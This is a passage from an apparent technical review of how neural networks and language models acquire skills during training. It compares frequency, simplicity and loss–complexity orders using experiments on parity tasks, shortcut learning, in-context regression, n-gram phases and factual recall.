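where A_ij is the strength of the edge from i to j, L_j is the current loss on skill j and η controls how strongly the shares respond. In practice, the algorithm adds up the losses from several recent rounds. A skill gets a large share if the model is still bad at it, or at other skills that it helps.

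Suppose a prerequisite and a dependent skill both have a loss of 2, each helps itself with strength 1, and the prerequisite also helps the dependent skill with strength 0.5. With η = 1, the prerequisite gets 73% of the next round. Once its loss has fallen to 0.1, its share drops to 29%. Training therefore shifts gradually from the prerequisite to the dependent skill, without a fixed schedule.

On LEGO, SKILL-IT reached a final accuracy of 99.4%, about 36 points higher than random sampling. When the examples were ordered from easy to hard, as judged by a pretrained model's loss, the losses on four of the five skills stopped improving. On 23 Natural Instructions categories, SKILL-IT lowered the validation loss by 3.2% compared with random sampling. When the aim was to learn one skill, its loss was 5.3% lower for Spanish question writing and 13.6% lower for detecting a writer's stance than with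 training only on that skill. Much of this last gain came from including the helpful skills in fixed, equal shares.

In the largest test, Chen and colleagues continued training a model with 3 billion parameters on RedPajama, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text. The model was more accurate after training on 1 billion tokens in the proportions chosen by SKILL-IT than on 3 billion tokens drawn equally from the sources. But they fixed the proportions at the start, so the result supports choosing the right mixture but isn't evidence about order. The experiments in general started from pretrained models and deliberately changed the data. They show that some orders make learning more efficient, but not which order a model follows on an ordinary mixture.

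### The domino effect

Sometimes one skill starts improving just as another is finished. Liu and colleagues, in *Physics of Skill Learning*, call this pattern the domino effect and find that dependence between skills is only one of its causes. Two independent parity tasks, one common and one rare, also produced it because they competed for the parameter updates.

To test for dependence, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on three tasks with 32-bit inputs. The first two tasks were the parities of bits 1 and 2 and of bits 3 and 4, and the third was the parity of all four bits. The network had to answer all three on every sample, so the tasks were equally frequent. It began to learn the third task right after it had mastered the first two. Competition could also explain this order, since a four-bit parity produces a weaker gradient at first. To check, they replaced the third task with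 the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally complex but unrelated to the other two. The network learned this task much later, so learning the first two tasks must have helped it learn the original third.

#### Three models at different levels of detail

Liu and colleagues propose three models, each simpler than the one before. The Geometry model, described earlier, gives each skill a direction in parameter space. The Resource model drops the directions and keeps only the equation for u_i, the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned. The Domino model is the limit of the Resource model in which no updates are wasted and every skill is far more frequent than the next.

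Dependencies enter through the Resource model. Liu and colleagues multiply the learning rate of a skill by a factor B_i that depends on its prerequisites:

du_i/dt = −η · B_i · p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N_0)

For a skill that needs two others, B = (1 − u_1)^γ · (1 − u_2)^γ, which is 0 when the network has learned nothing of at least one prerequisite and 1 when it has fully learned both. In one simulation, skill 1 is the rarest and skill 3 the most frequent, but skill 3 needs skill 2 and skill 2 needs skill 1. The model learns them in the order 1, 2, 3, the reverse of frequency order.

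The form of B allows this, but the effect depends on γ. Liu and colleagues report decent agreement with the three-parity experiment for γ = 0.01. At that value, B is already 0.91 when the network has learned 1% of each prerequisite, so the third skill is hardly delayed. With γ = 10, B would be only 0.12 even when the network has learned 90% of each. Either the published value is a misprint or B accounts for little of the delay.

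#### Learning times and exponents

In the Domino model, the most frequent skill initially gets almost all the updates, so u_1 falls at a constant rate and the other skills barely change. When u_1 reaches zero, the second skill gets almost all the updates and advances at the same rate. The network still learns skills in order of frequency, but each skill now takes the same time t_0, however rare it is, so the network finishes skill k at time k·t_0.

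In the quantization model, the network instead learns skills in parallel, each in a time proportional to 1/p_k. The table compares the two models for p_k proportional to 1/k^(1+α). Liu and colleagues write the whole exponent as α, so their α is larger by 1.

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn skill k | Proportional to k^(1+α) | Proportional to k |
| Skill 100 compared with skill 1, α = 0.4 | 631 times as long | 100 times as long |
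| Exponent of the loss in training steps | α/(1+α), or 0.29 | α, or 0.40 |
| Exponent of the loss in parameters | α, or 0.40 | α, or 0.40 |

The Domino model therefore predicts equal exponents for steps and parameters, while the quantization model predicts a smaller one for steps. The evidence from language models is mixed. Given a parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a step exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. Data grows with steps in single-pass training, so the measured data exponent can be compared with these predictions. The original Chinchilla fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which is closer to the quantization model. The later replication gave 0.34 and 0.37, which is closer to the Domino model.

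Liu and colleagues also trained networks on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks, using four settings of Adam. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. One setting gave a consistently lower parameter exponent than the others, so the exponent can depend on the optimizer as well as the data.

If use frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, both models wrongly predict a parameter exponent of zero. The Geometry model gave 0.34 in that case, in simulations with 1,000 skills and far fewer parameters than skills, so the skills' directions overlapped. The match with Chinchilla's exponent is suggestive, but the simulated skills have no prerequisites and their number is arbitrary.

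#### Does competition cause the waiting?

Nam and colleagues speculate that treating skills as independent could still be a good approximation. They suggest that if a network learns common skills well before it starts on rare ones, the skills hardly interact, and the network repeats much the same process for each. In the Domino model, skills are also learned one after another, but this happens because they interact. Each skill holds back the updates to the next until it has been learned.

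Liu and colleagues tested this cause by removing the competition. They trained a network to compute x² and y² from x and y, where y was zero in 99% of samples. In almost all of 100 runs, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as x². They then split the network into two unconnected halves, one for each task. In most runs, the two halves finished learning at about the same time, although y was still zero in 99% of samples.

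So rarity alone didn't cause the delay, at least with the Adam optimizer, which rescales small gradients. By the 1/p rule, y² should have taken about 100 times as long to learn whether or not the network was split. Splitting a language model would be harder, because nobody knows how to divide its task into skills, and separate parts couldn't share prerequisites.

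## What happens when frequency and difficulty are varied separately?

In multitask sparse parity, all the subtasks are equally hard, so every theory that gives any weight to frequency predicts the same order. Ordinary text also makes the theories hard to tell apart, because its common skills are often simple. To separate the theories, an experimenter has to control how often a network needs a skill independently of how hard that skill is.

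### The four-cell test

The simplest design has four kinds of skill: common and easy, common and hard, rare and easy, and rare and hard. In the invented figures below, common skills help on 10% of samples and rare ones on 1%. Every skill saves 1 nat per use, and an easy skill adds 2 units of complexity. The last two columns give the free-energy crossovers when a hard skill adds 10 units and when it adds 40.

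| Kind of skill | Frequency order | Simplicity order | Loss–complexity order, hard = 10 units | Loss–complexity order, hard = 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, easy | Joint first | Joint first | 1st (90 samples) | 1st (90 samples) |
| Common, hard | Joint first | Joint last | 2nd (650) | 3rd (3,230) |
| Rare, easy | Joint last | Joint first | 3rd (1,460) | 2nd (1,460) |
| Rare, hard | Joint last | Joint last | 4th (9,100) | 4th (42,600) |

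The useful comparison is between a common, hard skill and a rare, easy one. Simplicity order is wrong if the network learns the hard skill first, and frequency order is wrong if it learns the easy one first. Loss–complexity order is consistent with either result, so a single run cannot test it. The experimenter has to change the frequencies until the network learns the two skills in the opposite order. Frequency order and simplicity order both predict that this will never happen as long as the common skill stays more common.

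The free energy predicts that the learning order swaps when the ratio of the two frequencies equals the ratio of complexity added per nat saved, whereas gradient descent predicts a swap when the frequency ratio equals the ratio of conditional complexities. The optimizer can also change where the swap happens. In the two-task experiment of Liu and colleagues, a tenfold difference in frequency only doubled the learning time with Adam.

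Each cell also needs several skills, because with only one pair, the less frequent skill could easily be learned first by chance. Minniti and colleagues repeated their test on 64 equally complex parity tasks, using new starting weights and reassigning the frequencies among the tasks. Across five runs, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time ranged from −0.63 to −0.80, so the order of learning did not follow frequency exactly.

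### Shortcuts: easy but unreliable features

Most experiments that control difficulty come from research on shortcut learning. A shortcut is an input feature that usually appears with the right answer but does not determine it, such as a water background in photographs of waterbirds. The network can use the shortcut or the "core" feature, which is harder to extract but more reliable.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built such a choice from strings of bits. The label is a function of one set of bits, the core feature. A function of a second, separate set of bits agrees with the label on a fraction ρ of the samples. The researchers set ρ and the number of bits in each function, then trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on fresh samples throughout training.

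When both functions were parities, with four bits in the shortcut, ten in the core feature and ρ = 0.9, the network learned the shortcut first. Their analysis of the first gradient step explains why. The signal for a parity shrinks by a factor of about √d for each extra bit, where d is the length of the input, and the shortcut's signal is also proportional to ρ − 1/2. Both difficulty and reliability affect the signal, but difficulty has the larger effect. In a 100-bit input, for example, a shortcut two bits shorter than the core feature has the stronger signal if it agrees with the label on more than about 50.5% of samples.

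The shortcut also delays learning of the core feature. Once the network predicts as well as it can from the shortcut alone, it is already right on most samples, and the gradient for the core feature is only 4ρ(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be without the shortcut. This factor is 0.36 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.04 for ρ = 0.99. In the experiments, the time to learn the core feature barely changed as ρ increased up to a threshold, then rose steeply. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. At ρ = 0.99, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

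These results contradict an order based on usefulness alone. At ρ = 0.9, the shortcut lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.33 nats and the core feature lowers it to zero, yet the network learned the shortcut first. The results also conflict with loss–complexity order when ρ is low. At ρ of about 0.6, the network learned the four-bit shortcut, then gradually lost it as it learned the ten-bit core feature. That shortcut saves only 0.02 nats. If complexity is proportional to the number of bits, the shortcut saves 0.005 nats per bit and the core feature 0.069, so the network should have learned the core feature first. It probably didn't because gradient descent takes far longer to find ten bits than four, a difficulty that the learning coefficient does not measure.

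The order was less clear with staircase functions, in which a short product of bits is a step towards a longer one. With a seven-bit shortcut, a 14-bit core feature and ρ = 0.9, the network learned both over the same period. Some methods for removing shortcuts train a network briefly, on the assumption that it will learn only the shortcut, and then give more weight to the samples it gets wrong. Qiu and colleagues found that these methods failed to pick out the right samples in the staircase task.

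#### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) independently varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often it alone gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They controlled availability mainly by making the feature's signal in the input larger or smaller. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's was never higher.

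They trained networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier. When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the other feature's, they relied on it too much even though its predictivity was only 0.85. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear networks had almost none. The same happened with images in which the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, an image classifier, relied too much on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable of the two.

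Availability in this sense differs from complexity as singular learning theory defines it. Multiplying a feature's signal by 64 has the same effect on the network's output as multiplying the weights that read the signal by 64. This rescaling leaves the learning coefficient unchanged, so it changes the free energy only through the prior. But the larger signal gives gradient descent a larger gradient. The bias that Hermann and colleagues measured therefore supports a gradient-based account, in which the ease of extracting a feature can outweigh its usefulness.

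The experiments measured which feature the trained networks relied on, not which they learned first. A network could have learned both at the same time and relied more on one. The two properties are also harder to separate when experimenters measure availability instead of setting it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became a better predictor of the label.

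In both sets of experiments, the shortcut and the core feature are two ways to answer the same question, so learning one makes the other less useful. Changing the shortcut's reliability changes the saving per use, δ, but not the use frequency, p. In the quantization model, skills are separate, and learning one does not make the others less useful.

### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

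Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their parameters. Experiments on this ability, called in-context learning, offer the most direct evidence for the loss–complexity tradeoff in transformers.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 examples. Each example is a list of eight numbers, x, with a result, y, which is a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise. The weights stay the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer has to infer them from the earlier examples to predict the next result. Each set of weights is a "task" and comes from a fixed list of M tasks.

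There are two good ways to make the predictions:

- The general solution, called ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples in the sequence. It works equally well for tasks that are not on the list.
- The specialised solution stores all M tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has the lowest possible error on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

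The general solution's complexity does not depend on the number of tasks, whereas the specialised solution should become more complex as tasks are added. The specialised solution's advantage in loss also shrinks, because a long list of tasks covers the range of possible weights almost as well as the general method does.

Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three patterns and found all three. With few tasks, the transformer learned the specialised solution directly. With between 16 and 128 tasks, its error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as it specialised. With 362 tasks or more, it reached the general solution and stayed there. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions.

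They also compared the outputs of all the networks on the same 512 sequences throughout training. One of the two main directions in which the outputs varied matched the difference between the general and the specialised solutions. With more tasks, the networks' paths bent further towards the general solution before turning away.

#### What the complexity estimates add

This looks like the crossover from singular learning theory. To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the learning coefficients of the fully trained networks. The specialised solution's estimate rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the general solution's at about the number where the temporary general phase began to appear. With fewer tasks, the specialised solution was both simpler and more accurate, so the formula does not predict a general phase.

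In the middle runs, a preference for accuracy alone would not produce the general phase, and a preference for simplicity alone would not end it. But the theory agrees with the results only qualitatively. The estimated complexity of the specialised solution stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, although the theory predicts that it should keep rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks had implemented this solution only incompletely. They also took the general solution's complexity from networks trained on many tasks, because no network trained on few tasks ended up with that solution.

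According to the formula, the specialised solution should always be favoured eventually, however many tasks there are, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of leaving the general solution. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations: the networks may have been too small, been trained too briefly or lost the ability to change, or training may differ from Bayesian inference in this respect. Their additional analysis did not settle the question.

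#### Predicting behaviour from the tradeoff

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied the same choice in three settings: linear regression, classification and a game with balls and urns. In the game, each sequence consists of draws from one urn, and the transformer predicts the colour of the next ball. It can either identify which training urn the balls came from or count the colours so far. As in the regression experiments, transformers moved towards the general method, counting, as the number of urns grew. With intermediate numbers of urns, they started with the general method and specialised later.

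Wurgaft and colleagues then wrote a formula for an ideal learner that weighs each method by its loss on the training data and its complexity. In the formula, the transformer's prediction is a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, and the weights change gradually during training. The formula has three free parameters for each setting and does not use the transformer's own parameters. After they fitted it to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, it also predicted the transformer's next-token outputs for other combinations, "almost perfectly" by their description.

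This is a much more detailed test than comparing two solutions at the end of training. It doesn't explain why transformers make the tradeoff, because the framework assumes a bias towards simple solutions. In singular learning theory, the same preference follows from the volume of parameter settings around each solution. The success of a weighted average also fits poorly with the idea that skills are all-or-nothing, since midway through the transition the transformer behaves as if it partly had each method.

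Their experiments confirmed their prediction that the switch from the general to the specialised method comes later as the number of tasks grows, and that the delay grows more than proportionally. The simplest version of frequency order predicts a smaller delay. Each of M tasks appears in 1/M of the sequences, so a network that needed a fixed number of examples of each task would take twice as long when M doubled. By the free-energy formula, n/log n at the crossover would be four times as large if doubling M doubled the added complexity and halved the saving in loss.

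But the longer delay could have causes other than complexity. Adding tasks makes each one rarer, raises the complexity of storing them all and reduces what storing them saves. A theory based only on frequency and savings would also predict a delay that grows faster than the number of tasks. The number of training tasks controls which solution the network ends up with, but varying it cannot separate the effects of frequency, complexity and savings.

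### Separate skills of unequal difficulty

Fewer experiments vary the difficulty of skills that a network could learn side by side. Two of them come from Minniti and colleagues.

The parent and child tasks described earlier are a partial test, because the child is harder and the researchers varied only how often each task appeared. Networks learned the parent first even when the child was slightly more common, which contradicts frequency order. They usually learned the child first when it was five times as common, so they don't follow simplicity order either. The order reverses when the child is somewhere between 2 and 5 times as common as the parent. Every account that combines frequency with difficulty predicts such a reversal.

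The swap does not measure a fixed difficulty for the child, though. In the larger hierarchy, each level of depth added 14% to learning time, which would put the swap at a ratio of about 1.14, yet parents were still learned first in nearly all pairs at a ratio of 2. Samples of the child may also have helped the network learn the parent, because the parent is part of the child's computation.

In the 32 NAND tasks, the three-bit parity that eight tasks share helps on more samples than any one task's private bit, so the network should learn the parity first if frequency sets the order. On the task that the researchers examined, the network learned the parity at step 12,550, about 17 times later than the private bit.

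Assuming all 32 tasks were equally common, the shared parity appeared eight times as often. The number of ways to choose the relevant bits is a proxy for difficulty. There are 155 times as many ways to choose three bits from 32 as to choose one, and dividing 155 by eight predicts a delay factor of about 19. The agreement with the measured 17 is probably partly luck, since it comes from one task in one run and the proxy is crude. But the parity's higher frequency clearly did not make up for its greater difficulty.

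#### Thirty-two regression tasks

The closest published experiment to a four-cell test is probably in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026). They trained a simple linear network on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each with its own frequency. To solve a task, the network has to track certain directions in the input, and each direction accounts for a known share of the task's loss. A task is complex if its loss is spread over many directions. A network of width N can track at most N directions.

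Their first theorem is that the best network of width N keeps the N directions with the highest utility, where a direction's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the loss that the direction removes. This utility is p·δ from the quantization model, applied to directions instead of whole tasks. Because every direction takes up one unit of width, its utility is also the reduction in loss per unit of capacity, so usefulness order and loss–complexity order are the same for directions.

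A network can learn whole tasks in order of difficulty or of frequency, depending on how much more frequent the common tasks are. Suppose an easy task has all its loss in one direction, a hard task spreads the same loss equally over ten directions, and common tasks are five times as frequent as rare ones. A growing network learns the common, easy task at a width of 1, the rare, easy one at 2, the common, hard one at 12 and the rare, hard one at 22. If common tasks are instead 20 times as frequent, the network learns the common, hard task before the rare, easy one. The order switches at a ratio of ten because a hard task has ten directions.

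In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues gave all the tasks the same complexity and varied only their frequencies. The losses of networks of different widths closely matched the theorem's predictions, and wider networks did better mainly on rare tasks. In other experiments they varied the tasks' complexity, and they report that narrow networks use their capacity for tasks that are frequent or simple. This supports the view that both frequency and difficulty matter, but the network is linear, so learning these tasks involves nothing like the search for hidden bits that makes parities hard. The theorem also describes the order in which tasks are learned as width increases, not as training proceeds, though Huang and colleagues expect the stages of training to follow the same ranking.

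#### The same frequency, differently spaced

Their experiments also show that average frequency leaves out how a task's examples are spaced, which can affect learning. They withheld one rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned until the next batch. Narrow networks lost it because updates for the common tasks overwrote it, and they had to start again each time. Two skills of equal frequency and difficulty can therefore emerge at different times if the examples of one come in clusters.

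Huang and colleagues repeated this test in language models from the OLMo family, ranging from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted short sequences for two invented tasks, comparing tokens by a hidden order and modular addition, into ordinary training text. When the same number of comparison examples arrived at longer intervals, the model's final loss on the task was higher. Larger models learned comparison at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and models learned more frequent versions of the task sooner.

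These runs test frequency but not difficulty. Huang and colleagues say they left complexity out because it is hard to define for natural tasks. Their settings suggest that it mattered, since to compare model sizes they inserted modular addition about 3,250 times as often as the comparison task. Without a measure of how much harder addition is, we can't tell from this gap whether difficulty and frequency trade off as any of the theories predicts.

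#### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a nonlinear network on separate skills of all four kinds (frequent or rare, easy or hard), varied the frequencies until the frequent, hard skill and the rare, easy one swapped places in the learning order, and compared the swap with the skills' measured complexities. An experimenter could do this with a small change to multitask sparse parity, using three-bit and four-bit subtasks and assigning their frequencies at random.

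A three-bit subtask and a four-bit subtask both save one bit per use. If complexity is proportional to the number of neurons, the free energy predicts that the four-bit subtask would be learned first once it is about 1.3 times as common as the three-bit one. If learning time is instead proportional to the number of possible sets of bits in a 100-bit input, the four-bit subtask would have to be about 24 times as common, or about 50 times with the weaker dependence on frequency that Michaud and colleagues measured, p^(−0.81).

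## In what order do language models acquire skills during pretraining?

In ordinary pretraining, when a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text, nobody chooses how often each skill helps. Researchers can still test saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to see when it becomes able to do each task. Liu and colleagues did this for 91 tasks in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026). Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that language models learn skills in a stable order that is similar across models, with simple tasks coming before the tasks that combine them.

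Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural, naming a country's capital or working out who "she" refers to. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations, such as changing a verb to its gerund and putting it in capital letters ("run" becomes "RUNNING").

Liu and colleagues tested models from four families: OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), LLM360 (two models of 7 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model over at most the first trillion tokens of training. They report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. The Pythia checkpoints could be closer together because those runs ended at about 300 billion tokens.

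In the main analysis, a task counts as emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gets more than 80% of the answers exactly right. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged early in every model. Changes of case followed, then plurals and gerunds, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

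### How much of the agreement is about order?

Part of this agreement is about which tasks the models never learned, because Liu and colleagues give every task that a model has not learned by the end of training the same final rank. If two models failed the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34. With 30 shared failures, it would be about 0.69. Twelve is realistic because 12 of the composites ask for a reversed string, and the models usually scored zero on those throughout training. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would measure learning order better.

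The choice of threshold matters as well. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for 36 pairs of models.

| A task has emerged when accuracy first reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

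Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models reaching relative thresholds too easily, but a fixed threshold has its own bias. A task on which all models end up mediocre crosses 80% late or never, even if most of the improvement came early. Fixed thresholds therefore partly rank tasks by how well models eventually do them, which relative thresholds leave out. The stable order is the order in which tasks become usable, which may differ from the order in which models improve on them.

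Lucky guesses are a smaller concern. Some tests are short, including three logic tasks with 12 questions each. If the answers are true or false, a guessing model gets at least 10 of 12 right about 2% of the time, so it could cross the threshold by chance at one of 20 checkpoints. Requiring success at three checkpoints in a row guards against this, and the mean correlation stayed close to 0.8 under that rule.

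### Would different training data change the order?

The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, are the same size, but Amber's training data are mostly natural language and Crystal's lean towards code. The orders in which they acquire skills correlate at 0.87. If frequency alone determined the order, changing how often the data call for each skill should change it. The correlation therefore counts against pure frequency order, unless the skills are about equally common in both mixtures.

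Skill frequencies would not have to match very closely between the two mixtures to produce similar learning orders. If frequencies typically vary by a factor of 10 across skills within one mixture, and the frequency of the same skill typically differs by a factor of 3 between the two mixtures, a learner that followed frequency exactly would produce two orders with a correlation of about 0.87. Some skills may well differ in frequency by more than a factor of 3 between code and prose, but nobody has counted how often each skill occurs in them.

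Model size seems to matter at least as much as the data mixture. The Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters trained on the same text, but the orders in which they learned skills correlate at only 0.72. In the simplest version of the quantization model, both should learn the same skills in the same order until the smaller one reaches its capacity. Some of the difference must be noise, but we can't tell how much without repeated runs of each model.

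Simplicity order predicts no change between mixtures. Loss–complexity order predicts some change, but usually less than frequency order does, because a skill's complexity can stay the same when its frequency changes. The high correlation between Amber and Crystal therefore favours theories that include complexity, but only weakly, since Liu and colleagues measured neither the frequency nor the complexity of their skills. Copying, for instance, is probably both common and easy to compute. They also cite a 2025 study by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, which found that mathematical skills emerge in an order that correlates with the human curriculum, although the training data arrive in random order. Elementary arithmetic is also more common in text than advanced mathematics, so that finding doesn't separate frequency from complexity either.

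The most informative tasks would be those whose position in the learning order changed. If frequency drives the order, the tasks that Crystal learned relatively early should be the ones needed more often in code.

### Do composites come after their parts?

In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. Liu and colleagues don't explain the total of 76, which is twice the number of composite tasks. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, with no ties, each outcome would occur in about 25 cases, so the result is far from chance.

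However, the count favours the hypothesis in two ways. A composite counts as a success if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts, or if it never emerges, as with most composites that require reversing a string.

Ties also make it hard to test Arora and Goyal's theorem, which implies that composite skills arrive at a similar scale to their parts. The results conflict with composites and parts arriving together only if the gaps between them are longer than the checkpoint spacing, and the count records the order of arrival but not the size of the gaps. A delay of 10 billion tokens could easily look like a tie, and the theorem allows much longer delays.

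A composite skill can also cross a fixed accuracy threshold later than its parts even if the model doesn't have to learn how to combine them. If a model gets each of two operations right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets both right only 64% of the time. It needs about 89% accuracy on each to reach 80% on the composite. A composite emerging later than its parts is therefore not enough to show that the model had to learn how to combine them.

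The 22 inversions are evidence against the idea that skills have strict prerequisites, as are the child tasks that networks learned before their parents in Minniti and colleagues' experiments. All three cases in which the composite was learned before both of its parts involve giving a first letter. The simple version of that task can take a whole sentence as input, while the composites use single words or very short expressions, so the task may be harder on its own than inside the composite.

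### Short word patterns before long ones

The best-replicated pattern in pretraining concerns n-grams, or sequences of n words. An n-gram model predicts each word from how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in the training text. A 1-gram model ignores context and uses only how often each word appears overall.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared language models with n-gram models for n from 1 to 5. They used 1,418 checkpoints from transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

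The models' predictions were first closest to those of the 1-gram model, then the 2-gram model, and so on up to the 5-gram model. As the match with longer patterns improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models. When word frequency mattered most, a word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and how close its meaning is to the context together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. After the earliest training steps, they always explained at least half. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram model would predict.

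This sequence is even more stable than the order of the 91 tasks. When a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. The data and the prediction task are therefore more likely to explain the sequence than the details of the architecture.

Short patterns are both more common and simpler than long ones, so frequency order, simplicity order and loss–complexity order all predict the sequence that Michaelov and colleagues saw. To tell them apart, we would have to compare long, common patterns with short, rare ones. A correlation over all test words can't do this because it averages the two together.

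The timing is some evidence against the idea that each pattern needs a fixed number of examples. If it did, models should enter each phase after seeing about the same number of tokens. The models that trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which trained on about 2 million per step, so they had seen far fewer tokens by then. However, the two groups also trained on different text collections, which could explain some of the difference.

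#### Holding frequency fixed

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) reports an experiment that separates the length of a pattern from its frequency. Picozzi trained networks on an artificial language containing facts, each with a right answer and one alternative, and randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to shallow or deep evidence. With deep evidence, only the longer pattern distinguishes the right answer from the alternative, so the network has to use it.

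The facts with deep evidence took about 4.3 times as long to learn, based on the 10th to 20th percentiles of the learning times. In a second study, which tested three transformer designs on two artificial languages, they took between 1.75 and 2.86 times as long across the six combinations. Since the facts were otherwise identical, frequency alone cannot explain the delay. The result doesn't separate simplicity order from loss–complexity order, because frequency did not vary. Separating them would require making the deep facts more common until the networks learned them first.

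### Common words and common facts

Frequency seems to explain almost all of the order in which language models learn single words. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four models and estimated when each one learned 611 words from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary. A word's log frequency explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in the models' learning times, compared with about 1% in children's. Adding word length, sentence length, concreteness and part of speech increased the range for the models only to between 92% and 95%.

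Their definition of learning accounts for some of this. A word counts as learned when the model's surprisal, its loss on the word in bits, has fallen halfway from chance level to the lowest value it ever reaches. If chance level is 15 bits and the lowest value is 5, the halfway point is 10 bits. A model that predicts words only from their overall frequency has a loss of at most 10 bits on any word that makes up at least one in 1,024 tokens. The most common words therefore count as learned during the 1-gram phase, while rarer ones don't until the model learns to use the context.

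The other predictors had small effects, but in three of the four models, words that tend to occur in longer sentences were learned later than their frequency predicted. Chang and Bergen suggest that complex contexts may make words harder to learn.

#### Facts

Facts are closer to the quantization model's skills, since a model can plausibly learn one fact but not another. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object, such as "France" and "Paris".

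After 20 and 41 billion tokens, a fact's frequency was only weakly linked to the probability that the model recalled it. The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens and 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. These figures describe the average over many facts, and individual facts follow frequency much less closely.

Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for the number of documents in each language that best predicts whether the model recalls a fact. Their rule predicts recall if at least that many documents contain the fact, which applies the quantization model's fixed number of examples τ to facts. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of facts. Predicting that the model recalls every fact would have been right for about 80%. The model recalled only seven facts that appeared in fewer than 108 documents.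 By subtraction, it failed to recall about 200 facts that appeared in 108 or more.

In Arabic the errors went the other way. The best cut-off was 3,485 documents, and nearly all of the rule's mistakes were the 209 facts below it that the model still recalled. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The transfer is limited in scale and mostly concerns relations between named entities, but it means that a count in one language can greatly underestimate how much a model has learned about a fact.

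Counts of how often a fact appears in natural text can also be too high, because they may include documents that mention an entity without stating the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserts invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, so that the number of exposures is known exactly. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. Studies of natural text have found much slower learning, possibly because of overcounting. We would expect a logarithmic rise if different facts needed very different numbers of exposures, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If every fact needed the same number, accuracy would jump at that number.

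It is also hard to tell when a model has learned a fact, since it can sometimes guess the answer from related facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures recall as a function of the number of times the model has encountered a fact, instead of identifying a single moment of learning. *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of entities instead of matching strings, which should give better frequency estimates. It confirms that models recall frequent facts better, but finds that the trend over training differs between types of relation and entity.

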